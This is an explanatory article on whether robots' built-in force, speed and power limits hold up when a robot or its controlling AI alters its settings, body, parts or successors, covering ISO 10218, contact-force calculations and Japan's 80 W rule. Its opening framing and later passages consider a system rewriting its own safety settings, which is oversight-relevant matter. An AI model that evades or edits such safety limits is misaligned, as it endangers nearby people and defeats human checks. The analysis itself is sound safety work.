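# Whether physical limits built into robots survive self-modification and the design of successors

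## What counts as a built-in physical limit

A physical limit is a deliberate cap on what a robot's body can do, for example on its force, speed, energy, reach or the distance it can travel. Designers often build in such limits so that the robot can do little harm when something goes wrong. These limits matter most where robots and people share a room. Engineers know fairly well how they hold up when parts wear out or software crashes, but much less about how they hold up when the robot, or the software that runs it, can change the robot's settings, alter its body, order components or design the next robot.

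Suppose two robot arms hand parts to a worker at a bench. One has motors too weak to injure anybody, even at full power. The other is strong enough to lift an engine block but is programmed to move gently. On an ordinary day the worker would not notice the difference. If a fault or a new program then commands both arms to use full power, the weak arm shoves the worker, but the strong one can break bones.

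Engineers who design arms for close work with people make much the same distinction. *Design Considerations and Robustness to Parameter Uncertainty in Wire-Wrapped Cam Mechanisms* (2023) separates active safety measures, which are in the control system's code, from passive ones, which are in the mechanics. Low-powered motors are a passive measure, and they help most when the control system fails altogether. Wire-wrapped cam mechanisms let designers use such motors by carrying the arm's own weight. In an unbalanced arm, the motors have to hold the arm up as well as do useful work, so the designer has to choose stronger ones, and that extra strength is also present in a collision.

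### Limits in the parts, monitored limits and instructions

An inherent limit comes from a robot's parts, such as a small motor, a light arm, a soft surface or a steel stop. It works without software, but it depends on those parts staying unchanged. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, includes two measures of this kind. One keeps the driving force too low to create a hazard, and the other limits the mass or speed of the moving parts, and therefore their kinetic energy. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces the standard's 2010 text unchanged.

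The energy of a collision depends more strongly on a robot's speed than on its mass. When a robot part of effective mass *m* hits a body part of effective mass *h* that is free to recoil, the energy available to squeeze tissue is ½μv², where v is the closing speed and μ = *mh*/(*m* + *h*) is the "reduced mass". This formula leaves out any energy the motors add during contact. If *h* is 4 kg, tripling *m* from 4 to 12 kg raises μ only from 2 to 3 kg, and so raises the energy by half, while tripling the speed multiplies the energy by nine. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, concludes from this relation that lighter parts can safely move faster. Lightness alone, however, does little to limit the energy, because a light arm with a fast motor has a built-in limit on its mass but no meaningful one on its speed.

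A monitored limit is a cap that sensors and a safety controller enforce on a robot physically capable of exceeding it. The sensors measure speed, torque or contact. The safety controller compares each reading with a stored threshold and slows the robot or cuts the power if the reading is too high. For the limit to hold, every part of this system has to work and the threshold has to be correct. In the introduction to its 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) calls the integrity of the safety-related control system "of major importance", particularly where the system controls speed and force.

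Even when every part of the chain works, it acts late. A controller can make a heavy arm behave like a lighter one by measuring the contact force and moving the arm out of the way, but only after contact has begun. *AthenaZero* (2026), a paper on a low-inertia two-armed robot, points out that the robot's real inertia therefore governs the first impact. The review of safety constraints is more favorable to software and counts active control of inertia among the efficient ways to raise safe speeds. Part of the disagreement is about timing. A controller can reduce the inertia the arm presents to a likely collision by choosing a posture in advance, which helps from the first instant, although it can't reduce the arm's mass.

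The gentle program in the example above is an instruction. It controls what the robot does but doesn't change what the robot can do, so strictly speaking it is not a physical limit. A speed value in a task program and a sentence asking a language model to be careful are also instructions, if nothing separate checks the result. An instruction holds only as long as the controller follows it and nobody overwrites it.

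These categories do not match the usual division between hardware and software. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which covers robots run by large pre-trained AI models, classes collision sensors and artificial skin as hardware, and torque limits and virtual fences as software. But a collision sensor stops nothing unless a controller reacts to it, so here it counts as part of a monitored limit. A torque limit is monitored if a separate safety controller enforces it, but a mere instruction if the robot's ordinary program does.

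Other sources use these terms differently. In *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), "passive" safety includes both arms that cannot push hard and sensors that stop the robot after a collision. The closest match to the terms here is in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020), where "intrinsic" measures need no control equipment and "functional" ones do. It gives examples of both under power and force limiting, in which designers allow contact between robots and people but cap its force and pressure. The intrinsic examples are light components and flexible surfaces, and the functional ones are touch-sensitive and force-feedback control. So neither a product's label nor the quantity being limited shows which kind of limit the product has. The current standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has separate clauses for mechanical,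 electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic ways of limiting a robot's motion, so the edge of an arm's workspace may be set by a steel block or a stored number.

### Compliant joints

Compliance, the tendency to give under force, is the most common inherent limit after low weight and low power. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) lists three ways to reduce the energy of a collision through hardware: compliance in the links and actuators, energy-absorbing soft skin, and light construction. A soft inflatable arm can be safe without force sensors, which avoids the delay of waiting for a sensor reading.

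The standard compliant joint is the series elastic actuator, in which the motor drives the joint through a spring. In a stiff joint, a blow to the arm has to turn the motor and its gears before the arm can yield, and their inertia adds to the impact. With a spring, the arm yields at once, and the effect of the motor's inertia is delayed and reduced. Kojima and colleagues list these actuators among the devices that absorb shocks and restrict excessive force.

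The spring limits the shock, but it has much less effect on a sustained push. If the motor keeps turning, the spring winds up until it passes on the motor's full force, so capping that force requires a small motor or monitoring. The spring also makes monitoring easier, because its deflection shows how large the force is, so the same part can serve both an inherent limit and a monitored one. *Highly dynamic physical interaction for robotics* (2024) describes a device on this principle that adds active control to a springy mounting for the end effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm). Factories already fit compliant end effectors to rigid robots because it is cheap and works well, but removing the tool also removes the softness.

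### Remove the hazard, then protect, then warn

Under ISO 12100, machine designers apply protective measures in order of priority. They first remove or reduce the hazard through the design of the machine, then add guards and protective devices against what remains, and finally warn users about any hazard still left. For the strong arm at the bench, the designer would first ask whether a smaller motor could do the job, then add a light curtain that stops the arm when someone reaches in, and finally put a sign on the wall. Warnings may not replace either of the earlier steps.

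The standard's reason is that measures inherent to the machine "are likely to remain effective", whereas experience shows that even good safeguards can fail, people can violate them, and users may ignore instructions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) contains almost the same sentence, so the ranking is old and settled. But it rests on experience with ordinary machines, so applying it to a machine that alters itself is an extrapolation, if a natural one.

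ISO's category of inherently safe design is wider than "inherent limit" as defined above. It includes some measures that work through the control system, such as keeping a vehicle's speed or a crane's range of movement within safe values. A designer can therefore satisfy the first step, at least in part, with a software cap. Under the standard's conditions for such caps, users should not be able to reprogram the application software. Where the job requires reprogramming, locks or passwords should restrict access to the safety-related part. The designer must also determine where safety functions share a system with other functions, and how accessible those safety functions are.

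ISO is revising the standard and, after two rejected drafts, released a third in the summer of 2026. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, lists 14 September as the deadline for comments. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by a seller of risk-assessment software, the flowchart for the three steps is unchanged. The draft adds "unintended self-developing behaviour" of AI to the machine states designers must consider, calls for protection of safety functions against unauthorised changes, and drops the note about safety functions that share a system with other functions. Protection against unauthorised changes addresses tampering by an intruder better than changes made by a control system whose owner has allowed it to adjust itself.

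Even if inherent limits are the best protection, designers can't make every robot weak, because many jobs need strength. A robot that can lift a patient or a gearbox can also hurt someone, so the more useful a robot's body is, the more its safety has to depend on monitoring. ISO 12100 allows for this by having designers add safeguards when design alone is not practicable. Kojima and colleagues go further and give software constraints a crucial role in preventing hazardous behaviour, since they expect robots to move from fenced factory cells into homes and restaurants and do varied work there.

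### Four kinds of change

A limit survives a change if it still holds afterwards without anyone outside the system having to restore it. Whether it does depends on the change, partly because a limit can be built into many parts of a robot system. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, says an industrial robot system includes the arm, the end effector, the computers and programs, the power sources, the sensors and the communication links.

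The mildest change is to settings or software. A limit survives this change if the robot stays within it under every setting the system can write, including ones it has not tried. Inherent limits survive easily, since new code does not change a motor's size. A monitored limit survives if the system cannot change the safety controller or its thresholds, and an instruction survives only if the new software contains it. In practice, it is hard to tell which kind of limit a robot has, because a powerful motor held to a third of its force by a setting in its electronics looks exactly like a weak motor from the outside.

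A change to the body, such as a longer link, a heavier forearm or a different tool, can undermine an inherent limit directly. It can also leave the limit in place but make it less protective. An arm pressing with the same force does more damage through a narrow tool than through a broad pad, because the force falls on a smaller area. Monitored limits have a further weakness, because the controller's model of the body may be out of date. ISO's standard for industrial robots has clauses on setting the payload and the tool's position, and it separately covers changed or added components.

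Bought parts need separate treatment. A robot that can only rearrange its existing parts is limited by their strength and energy. Once it can buy new ones, its limits depend on what suppliers will sell, who pays and who installs the parts. Whether a built-in limit survives then depends more on the robot's surroundings than on the robot itself. The limit survives if no part the robot can obtain would lift it, or if the robot cannot get such a part installed.

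The last kind of change is a successor, a new robot that an earlier system designed, built or helped to build. A force cap belongs to one body, so the old robot's small motor does not limit the new robot. An exact copy has the same cap automatically, but a new design has it only if something in the design process requires or favors it, such as a rule, a fixed parts list or an objective that rewards low force. If a human engineer notices that the cap is missing and restores it, human oversight has worked, but the limit has not survived in the sense used here.

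### Limits and shortcomings

Many robots are weak, slow or short of energy only because nobody has managed to improve them. These are shortcomings that engineers are working to remove, not deliberate limits. A weakness is usually a shortcoming if the designers would accept more force or a longer running time at no extra cost. Under ISO 12100, designers put a machine's safety ahead of its ability to do its job, so a cap they chose for safety should stay in place when a stronger part becomes affordable. A shortcoming has no such protection, so its disappearance from the next model is little evidence of whether deliberate limits last.

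Some features improve both safety and performance. Low inertia makes collisions milder, and researchers also want it for quick tasks such as catching a ball. Such features may well persist from one design to the next because they serve both goals. Caps that reduce performance, such as a low limit on force, are the harder cases.

The question is whether a limit deliberately built into a robot's body still holds, without outside help, once the system can change its settings or body, buy parts or design the next robot. The published evidence is of several kinds. Commercial arms, battery-powered machines and successive humanoid models show where manufacturers set limits and which ones they raise. Field records of people removing safety devices concern human motives and human access. Laboratory experiments cover robots that alter their own bodies, machines that copy themselves from supplied parts,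 and AI systems that design robots or order components. EU law sets duties for the makers of machines that change through learning. There is also a theoretical argument that a limited robot need not build limited successors.

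## Force and speed caps on collaborative robot arms

A collaborative robot arm, or cobot, is an industrial arm designed to work near people, often without a fence. Most cobots have light links, rounded edges and many sensors. They make a good first case because the rules for them contain numbers, so one can calculate how a change to the robot affects a limit.

The rules are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the arm as the manufacturer sells it. Part 2 covers the finished installation, which an integrator assembles from an arm, an end effector, a program and other equipment. ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares them with the 2011 editions clause by clause. The most significant change in Part 2 is that it now includes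 most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that set limits on contact between robots and people. Integrators used to consult that specification as a separate, advisory document.

The standard covers three ways for a person and a working robot to share a space. In hand guiding, the person holds the arm and steers it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it mild. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm before it can touch the person.

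### Power and force limiting

Before the arm starts its job, the integrator lists the ways it could hit or trap somebody and sorts them into two kinds. Contact is "transient" if the body part can recoil, as when the arm knocks a worker's elbow aside, and "quasi-static" if it can't, as when the gripper pins a hand to the table.

For each contact, the integrator looks up the force and pressure limits for the body part involved, which Part 2 lists for 29 regions of the body. The pressure limit usually matters most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and the force limit for broad contact with the arm or with padding, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The integrator uses these limits to work out how fast the arm may move, then enters a speed cap and a force cap in the arm's safety settings. Finally, the integrator measures the contact forces with a special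 instrument and lowers the caps if the readings are too high. The 2011 edition did not require this measurement.

While the arm operates, the safety controller continuously checks its speed. When the arm touches something, the torque in its joints differs from the value predicted for that motion and load. Some arms measure this torque with sensors, and others infer it from the motor current. If the estimated force passes the threshold, the controller stops the arm. The stop comes too late to soften the initial impact, so the speed cap has to be low enough to limit it.

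A cobot's low mass, rounded edges and soft coverings are inherent limits, or at least inherent forms of protection, while its speed cap and force threshold are monitored. In an ordinary cobot, much of the protection comes from the monitored limits. Cobots on the market also have a built-in speed ceiling of a sort. Taczała (2025), a robot product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, notes in the commentary *Changes to ISO 10218* that they cannot match the speed of other industrial robots even without force control. But that ceiling is usually well above the speed that the contact limits allow.

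### Speed and separation monitoring

In this method a laser scanner, camera or similar sensor measures how far away the nearest person is. The controller compares that distance with the smallest one at which the arm could still stop in time. In simplified form, that smallest distance is

S = v_H(t_r + t_s) + v_R·t_r + d_s + C

where v_H is the speed at which the person approaches, v_R the speed of the robot, t_r the time the system takes to react, t_s the time the arm then takes to stop, d_s the distance it covers while stopping, and C a margin for measurement error and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it. If the person is closer than S, the arm slows down or stops.

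Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s toward an arm moving at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate, stopping in another 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 m and the arm 0.25 m, so the required separation S is 0.89 m plus the margin. If a heavier workpiece increases the braking time to 0.5 seconds, S grows to 1.31 m plus the margin. A controller that still uses the old braking time will let the person come about 40 cm too close.

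Load affects how a robot stops. Hartmann and colleagues report that manufacturers must supply stopping measurements at 33, 66 and 100 percent of maximum speed, payload and extension for robots without a safety function that limits stopping time or distance. The newer functions address this by holding the robot to a stated stopping time or distance.

This method relies almost entirely on monitoring. The arm's mass and brakes determine how quickly it can stop, but nothing in its body prevents it from hitting someone hard if the sensor misses them. Because the method allows the arm to be strong and fast, Hartmann and colleagues expect it, or plain fencing, to remain the better choice for quick work.

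### From a pain threshold to a speed

The limits used in power and force limiting are based on the onset of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed an instrument against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the slow-contact values, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

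To turn a permitted force into a permitted speed, the specification models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the body part, and the spring is the flesh. The spring shortens until both masses are moving at the same speed, and at that moment the force reaches its peak. The energy in the spring is then F²/2k. Setting this equal to the collision energy from the previous section, ½μv², gives the rule:

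v = F/√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R and m_R = M/2 + m_L

- v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person at the moment of contact.
- F is the highest permitted force on that part of the body.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre.
- μ is the reduced mass of the two colliding bodies.
- m_H is the effective mass of the body part, meaning the mass that takes part in the recoil.
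- m_R is the effective mass of the robot.
- M is the total mass of the robot's moving parts.
- m_L is the mass of the load, including the tool.

ISO/TS 15066 derives this rule by assuming that the collision is completely inelastic, with no rebound. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* shows that the assumption is unnecessary, because any rebound comes after the force has peaked.

For a brief blow to the chest, the specification gives F = 280 N, k = 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and m_H = 40 kg. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 edition kept the specification's limit values, and *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* treats the two documents as technically equivalent on contact limits, so these constants still apply. If we ignore the gripper's mass, an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and no load has an effective mass of 10 kg. μ is then 8 kg, and the permitted speed is 280/√(8 × 25,000), or 0.63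 m/s. With a 10 kg load, μ rises to 13.3 kg and the permitted speed falls to 0.48 m/s.

| Load | Robot's effective mass | Reduced mass | Permitted speed | Force on the chest at 0.63 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 kg | 8.0 kg | 0.63 m/s | 280 N |
| 5 kg | 15 kg | 10.9 kg | 0.54 m/s | 327 N |
| 10 kg | 20 kg | 13.3 kg | 0.48 m/s | 361 N |

The last column is the important one for a limit that has to survive a change. If the arm picks up 10 kg and keeps to its old speed cap, the calculated force is 29 percent over the limit. The safety controller has not failed, since it is still enforcing 0.63 m/s, but 0.63 m/s is no longer the right number. (The limits mark the onset of pain, so a blow of 361 N would probably hurt rather than cause serious injury.)

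A lower speed cap would have remained adequate despite the change of load. However heavy the robot and its load, μ can never exceed the 40 kg of the chest, so at 0.25 m/s the calculated force stays below 250 N. A cap with a large margin can therefore remain adequate after a change of load that makes a cap tuned to an empty gripper inadequate. But the lower cap slows the robot, so integrators have a commercial reason to tune the cap to a particular load instead.

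That result holds only for a person who is free to recoil. If the worker's back is against a wall, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* recommends treating the body part as infinitely heavy, so μ equals the robot's effective mass and no longer has a ceiling. With the same 280 N, the permitted speed is then 0.56 m/s without a load and 0.40 m/s with one. For trapped people, ISO/TS 15066 keeps the same masses but lowers the permitted force.

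The term M/2 also ignores posture, although an arm's effective mass depends on how its joints are bent and on the direction of the blow. In a posture where the true effective mass is larger than the formula's value, the arm may move faster than it should. In experiments cited in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the term often made robots slower than safety required, but it also missed some local effects that could endanger people. According to the specification, the thresholds come from a limited set of data. Those data are from healthy adults, so the thresholds may not suit other people.

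The speed formula does not include motor power, which some older rules capped in watts. Stronger motors would therefore leave the calculated speed unchanged unless they made the arm heavier. However, they would let the arm press harder after the initial impact, and only the monitored force threshold would then keep it from pressing on the worker with the motors' full strength.

### The same arm with a different tool

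A new end effector changes both the load and the contact area. Where pressure is the governing limit, the permitted force is the permitted pressure times the area, and the permitted speed is proportional to that force. Replacing a fingertip that touches the body over 2 cm² with one that touches it over 1 cm² therefore halves the permitted speed. Added mass affects the speed only through a square root, so the 10 kg load in the example lowers it by only 23 percent. A light, narrow tool can therefore require a bigger slowdown than a heavy, blunt one.

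The danger also depends on the workpiece. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) gives the example of a small hot metal bolt, which is more harmful than a large box of paper tissues. For the same reason, the standard defines a "robot application" as a machine that includes the arm, its end effector, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment.

Therefore, no arm is collaborative by itself. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from both parts, and Part 2 explains that "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application". The wording matters in practice because, as *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* warns, people who think a cobot is safe by design may neglect the controls it needs.

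Mounting an arm on a moving base raises a similar problem. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s relative to its base, and the base slides along a rail at 0.5 m/s in the same direction, the gripper approaches a bystander at 0.75 m/s. A speed calculated only from the joints would be 0.25 m/s, even if the joint readings were correct. Nelson Shea, a compliance officer at the cobot maker Universal Robots who chaired the working group behind the revision, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that manufacturers now have to explain how to make the robot's speed limit cover the motion that such an extra axis adds.

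### Class I robots

The new Part 1 divides industrial robots into two classes. A robot is in Class I if its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg, its top speed is no more than 250 mm/s, and its maximum force is no more than 50 N, about the weight of a 5 kg object. Every other robot is in Class II.

Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots* that manufacturers establish these figures from the arm's maximum capability, ignoring any limit that the robot's controls or safety functions impose. A strong arm that software limits to 50 N is therefore in Class II. This rule is the closest the standard comes to recognising an inherent limit.

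The force limit is also strict. According to Ferraro and colleagues, 50 N is below the onset of pain for every part of the body in the Mainz study. Spread over 0.5 cm², it produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is also below the onset of pain. However, they found that the final draft gave the minimum contact area as 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another.

Class I robots can have simpler controls because they are weak. Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from PL a, the lowest, to PL e. PL d permits an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and PL b less than ten. Class II robots generally need PL d for their safety functions, while Class I robots need only PL b, which a manufacturer can achieve with a single control channel that nothing else checks. (The standard also accepts equivalent grades on a second scale, the safety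 integrity level: SIL 2 for Class II and SIL 1 for Class I.) According to KEBA, a maker of robot controls, a safety function also has to monitor a Class II robot's speed while someone is teaching it at reduced speed. Class I robots don't need this monitoring because they can't exceed 250 mm/s.

Allowing simpler controls on a Class I arm is sensible as long as the arm stays as it is. If somebody fits stronger motors, the inherent limit that justified those controls is gone. The arm then belongs in Class II but still has the weaker controls, so it lacks both its original limit and the better monitoring that a Class II arm would have had from the start.

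Fitting a new tool can undo the protection without any change to the motors. The 50 N limit applies to the manipulator, which does not include the end effector. An arm that presses with 50 N through a 5 mm² tip exerts 1,000 N/cm², ten times the figure above, and is still in Class I. Taczała points out that the class describes the robot's design and not its use, so a Class I robot can be dangerous in poor working conditions.

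Improving the controls afterwards is not simple either. Ferraro and colleagues consider a protective stop that depends on both the arm and the end effector. If the arm's part of the stop is rated PL b, the whole stop is rated PL b at most, even if the end effector's part is rated higher. For a riskier job, the integrator has to add an independent safety function outside the arm or start with an arm that has better controls.

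Few robots are likely to qualify for Class I, since IBF Solutions expects the vast majority to fall into Class II. Taczała suggests using Class I robots for laboratory work, electronics assembly, sorting light products and teaching, but rules them out for many processes in car making, metallurgy and furniture making. So the standard's clearest inherent limit applies mainly to robots whose jobs need little force.

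### Safety settings and cybersecurity

Outside Class I, most of the protection comes from settings, and the 2025 edition has many more requirements covering them. According to Nelson Shea, Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, whereas the 2011 edition required only a few. The new Part 1 also has fuller rules for limiting motion through software. Hartmann and colleagues think the new terminology may reflect a move from physical stops to limits monitored by software. Software limits make installations more flexible, but someone can also change them without tools.

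Two sets of new requirements address this. The first covers the settings of safety functions, such as the speed cap in the worked example. The configuration system must produce identifiers and a checksum, a short code calculated from the settings. If any setting changes, the checksum almost certainly changes, so an inspector can see whether the robot still has the configuration that the integrator tested. Part 2 also requires these settings to be protected against unauthorised change.

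The second is cybersecurity, which the 2011 edition did not cover. Manufacturers and integrators must now carry out a threat assessment and add countermeasures if an attack could endanger people. Taczała's examples include closing network ports, changing default passwords, encrypting communications and requiring authentication before anybody can alter the safety configuration. The integrator must also tell the user what protection the installation has and what the user still has to do, such as installing updates.

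These measures should help monitored limits survive a new task program, even one written by an AI system, as long as the program can't edit the safety configuration. A checksum can show that a setting has changed, but not whether the new value is safe. Neither measure helps with the 10 kg load, where the settings are still as the integrator left them and the danger comes from the change in the robot's hand.

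The payload setting needs particular care because the controller uses it to predict the torque in each joint, then estimates contact force from the difference between predicted and measured torque. A wrong payload entry therefore makes the force estimate wrong, even when the sensors are accurate and the force threshold is correct.

### Where the standard applies

Europe and the United States have both adopted the new edition. IBF Solutions reports that the EU published references to the European versions in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows those versions is now legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover. European standards bodies must withdraw conflicting national standards by the end of March 2027.

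The American version of ISO 10218 is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The United States adopts the ISO standard under the name R15.06, as *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (The Robot Report, 2025) explains. A3 is the Association for Advancing Automation, the industry's trade association.

The standard applies to workplaces with adult workers. It doesn't cover robots in homes, hospitals or places open to the public, or hazards from the movement of a mobile base. The contact limits in Part 2 may still help someone designing a household robot, but the standard doesn't require anyone to apply them there.

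### When the installation changes

Factories routinely change a robot's tool, load or program, and the standard provides for this in several places. The integrator's risk assessment must consider 22 kinds of task, up from ten in 2011, and the list now includes changes to the application, software integration and reinstallation. The integrator must also check the safety settings and measure contact forces. For power and force limiting, the handbook must state the effective masses, the contact areas and the body limits that apply. Someone who later fits a heavier gripper can use those figures to repeat the calculation.

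Part 1 also requires the arm's manufacturer to provide instructions describing any tests needed after someone changes components or adds equipment that can affect the safety functions. Ferraro and colleagues call this a very important measure and quote wording that covers both hardware and software. However, the manufacturer only has to supply the instructions, so the measure's effect depends on somebody reading them and doing the tests.

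Many users buy equipment and integrate it themselves without realising that Part 2 applies to them. Nelson Shea writes that it does, because its requirements cover the integration, whoever does it.

The standard covers one kind of robot that changes its own body. Part 2 has a clause on end-effector exchange systems, which let an arm swap one tool for another without human help. The integrator can assess every tool in the rack beforehand and store a suitable speed for each, so a person has already approved each change the robot makes.

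Neither part has a clause on learning, or on a robot that redesigns its tools, rebuilds its arm or rewrites its own safety settings. The duties fall on manufacturers, integrators and users, and the procedures assume that one of them knows about a change and checks it. On Nelson Shea's reading, a change the robot made itself would presumably still count as integration, so a person or company would have to assess the new installation before anyone worked beside it. If an arm chose an unfamiliar tool mid-shift, there would be no time for that assessment. The old speed cap would stay in force until someone recalculated it, and whether it still protected anyone would depend on the margin the integrator had left.

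## Power ratings, batteries and tethers

A cobot's speed cap has to be recalculated when its load or tool changes. A limit on energy seems more reliable, because a robot can't do work with energy it doesn't have, whatever its load or program. Designers can limit the power of the motors (the energy they deliver each second), the energy the robot carries on board, or its connection to an outside supply. Japan wrote a limit on motor power into law.

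### Japan's 80 W rule

In July 1981, a worker at a Japanese transport equipment factory was servicing machinery beside a robot when the robot's arm pressed into the worker's back and caused fatal internal injuries. In *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, Kazuyuki Fujimori, a former head of a Tokyo safety training centre, traces Japan's special rules for industrial robots to this death. A labour ministry survey in 1982 found six robot accidents in 1981, five of them from contact with the robot's arm.

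The ministry's 1983 rules required employers to put up a fence, or take an equivalent measure, wherever contact with a running robot could endanger workers. The rules defined "industrial robot" to exclude machines whose drive motors had a rated output of 80 W or less, so these machines were also exempt from the rules on special training and inspection. Fujimori explains that the ministry thought such machines unlikely to hurt anyone, and that it also excluded some machines with simple, predictable movements.

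If a robot has several motors, the threshold applies only to the one with the highest rating, according to a summary by the Japan Robot Association (JARA, 2018). An arm with six 80 W motors therefore qualifies, although their combined rating is 480 W.

This gave manufacturers a clear design target. Kawada built its two-armed Nextage robot with motors of 80 W or less in every joint so that it could work next to people without a fence. *探れ! 次代の協業 ヒトとロボットがいる現場*, an article in the economy ministry's magazine METI Journal, describes a team of four Nextage robots and one person at a factory of the manufacturer Glory, where the person does the finishing work.

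For stronger robots, the alternatives to a fence included light curtains, pressure mats, or a rope with a warning sign if the employer briefed the workers. These measures keep people away from the robot or stop it when someone comes near, so they were of little use for close collaboration. Kawasaki Robotics' *e-News No. 25* (2013) simply told customers that robots above 80 W had to be fenced, and welcomed a government reform report that proposed a way to avoid this requirement.

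In the reform of 24 December 2013, the labour ministry changed its interpretation of the rule but not its wording. The ministry's leaflet *産業用ロボットと人との協働作業が可能となる安全基準を明確化しました* (2013) sets out two ways to use a stronger robot without a fence. An employer can either carry out a risk assessment and conclude that contact no longer endangers workers, or use a robot designed, built and installed to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, with a technical file and a declaration of conformity as evidence.

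The leaflet's guidance on risk assessment includes an example close to an inherent limit. Once ISO had finished working out which forces and energies were harmless, the ministry would accept a robot as harmless in that respect if its structure, "not its control", kept it below those values. This was only an example, though, and the route through ISO 10218 also accepted limits enforced by a safety controller. The 80 W exemption stayed in place, but after 2013 manufacturers no longer had to use weak motors to sell a robot for work beside people.

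### The 2006 thresholds

The same figure appeared in ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), the first edition of the international standard ISO 10218-1, which introduced criteria for robots that work directly with people. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that a robot had to meet one of three conditions: a speed of at most 0.25 m/s at the tool or its mounting flange, a maximum dynamic power of 80 W, or a maximum static force of 150 N.

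Power is force times speed, so an arm pushing with 150 N reaches 80 W at 0.53 m/s. The 150 N limit is stricter only below that speed. At 0.1 m/s, 80 W is enough for a push of 800 N. Because a robot had to meet only one of the two limits, a slow-moving robot that met the power limit could push much harder than 150 N.

Another fault of the 150 N figure was that it applied to the whole body. In 2009 the German accident insurers' research institute published provisional limits for 15 body regions, based on a survey of the literature (BGIA 2009). It allowed a clamping force of 220 N on the thigh, 150 N on the upper arm, 65 N on the face and 35 N on the front of the neck. The limit was below 150 N in nine of the 15 regions, so the ISO figure was too lenient for most of them and needlessly strict for a few others, such as the back and thighs.

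Haddadin and colleagues, who had run crash tests on a lightweight arm at the German Automobile Club's test centre, objected mainly that the three conditions were too strict. They thought the conditions, which they called "too undifferentiated", restricted robots for little gain in safety.

ISO deleted the 80 W and 150 N guide values in the 2011 edition. According to slides from Japan's occupational safety institute, *産業用ロボットの安全規格について（主に安全性能）* (2015), it did so because it was replacing limits on actuator output with limits on the force and impact that reach the body. In *Safety of Industrial Robots*, Fryman and Matthias (2012) wrote that designers could limit force under the new approach through the robot's build, safety-rated control, or both. They also called the injury data "still very scant", and ISO did not publish its replacement figures until 2016.

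The speed figure lasted longer, and the final draft of the current Part 2 treats contact below 0.25 m/s as safe in a reduced-speed mode. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) objects that a heavy enough robot breaks the contact-force limits even at that speed, and that the mode suits only blunt robots. The Class I category described in the previous section avoids much of this problem because it caps mass, speed and force together, whereas the 2006 edition required only one of its three conditions.

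### Why a wattage cap does not bound harm

A motor's rating limits how fast it can deliver energy, but a moving arm stores that energy and can release it much faster. The kinetic energy of a mass *m* moving at speed *v* is ½mv², so an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 2 m/s has 20 J. Ignoring losses, an 80 W motor delivers that much in a quarter of a second. If the arm then hits something and stops in a hundredth of a second, it releases the energy at an average of 2,000 W, which is 25 times the motor's rating.

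A spring or a raised load has the same effect. A weak motor can take ten seconds to lift 10 kg by a metre, but the load releases about 98 J if it falls. The 2006 standard's definition of an energy source includes potential and kinetic energy, neither of which appears on a motor's nameplate.

The rated output on a motor's nameplate is what the motor can sustain without overheating. Many servo motors can briefly produce two or three times their rated torque, and the current limit in the drive electronics often determines how far they can exceed it. So part of what looks like an inherent limit may be a setting. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues at the Japanese institute evidently did not take the safety of 80 W for granted, since they measured the force that motors of about that power exert on an operator (*The consideration on the safe work condition of industrial robots*, 2014).

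As in the previous section's speed calculations, the robot's mass matters most when the person can't recoil. In further impact tests, Haddadin and colleagues compared their lightweight arm with industrial robots weighing up to 2,350 kg. When the head was free to recoil, speed was the main factor, and the standard measure of head injury hardly rose with the robot's mass beyond a certain point. In their simulations of a trapped head hit at 2 m/s, the force on the upper jaw rose from 1,200 N with the lightweight arm, already enough to break the bone, to 23,600 N with the heaviest robot.

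A light arm with modest motors can also crush. As the arm nears full stretch, a small torque at the elbow produces a very large force along its length, just as a person can push hard with a nearly straight arm. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that their lightweight robot, moving slowly, could break a trapped upper jaw once the arm was within 27 cm of full stretch. A collision detector set to trigger at 5 percent of maximum torque would shrink this zone to about 2 cm, if it worked perfectly and the robot stopped at once. They thought designers could keep the arm out of the last 2 cm with little loss for ordinary jobs.

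Weak motors still help, because they take longer to bring an arm up to a dangerous speed and can't push as hard at any given speed. But a designer also has to cap mass and speed to limit the energy of a blow, and consider the arm's geometry to limit crushing force.

### Energy tanks

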